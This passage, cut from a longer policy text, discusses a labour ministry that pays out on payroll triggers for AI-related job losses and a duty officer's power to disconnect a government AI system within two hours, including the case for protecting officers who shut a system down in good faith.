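A person outside the responsible body can check each trigger. The labour ministry pays when the payroll figures fall far enough, so it doesn't have to decide whether AI caused a particular layoff, a judgement that would be slow and easy to dispute. It accepts that some of the money will go to people who lost their jobs for other reasons.

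The duty officer's power to disconnect a system will probably be the hardest to get through cabinet. An officer who shuts down the tax system at 3 a.m. because of a false alarm will lose the government money and embarrass it. Unless the rules protect officers who act in good faith, they will wait until a minister is awake to approve the shutdown, and the two-hour limit will have little effect.
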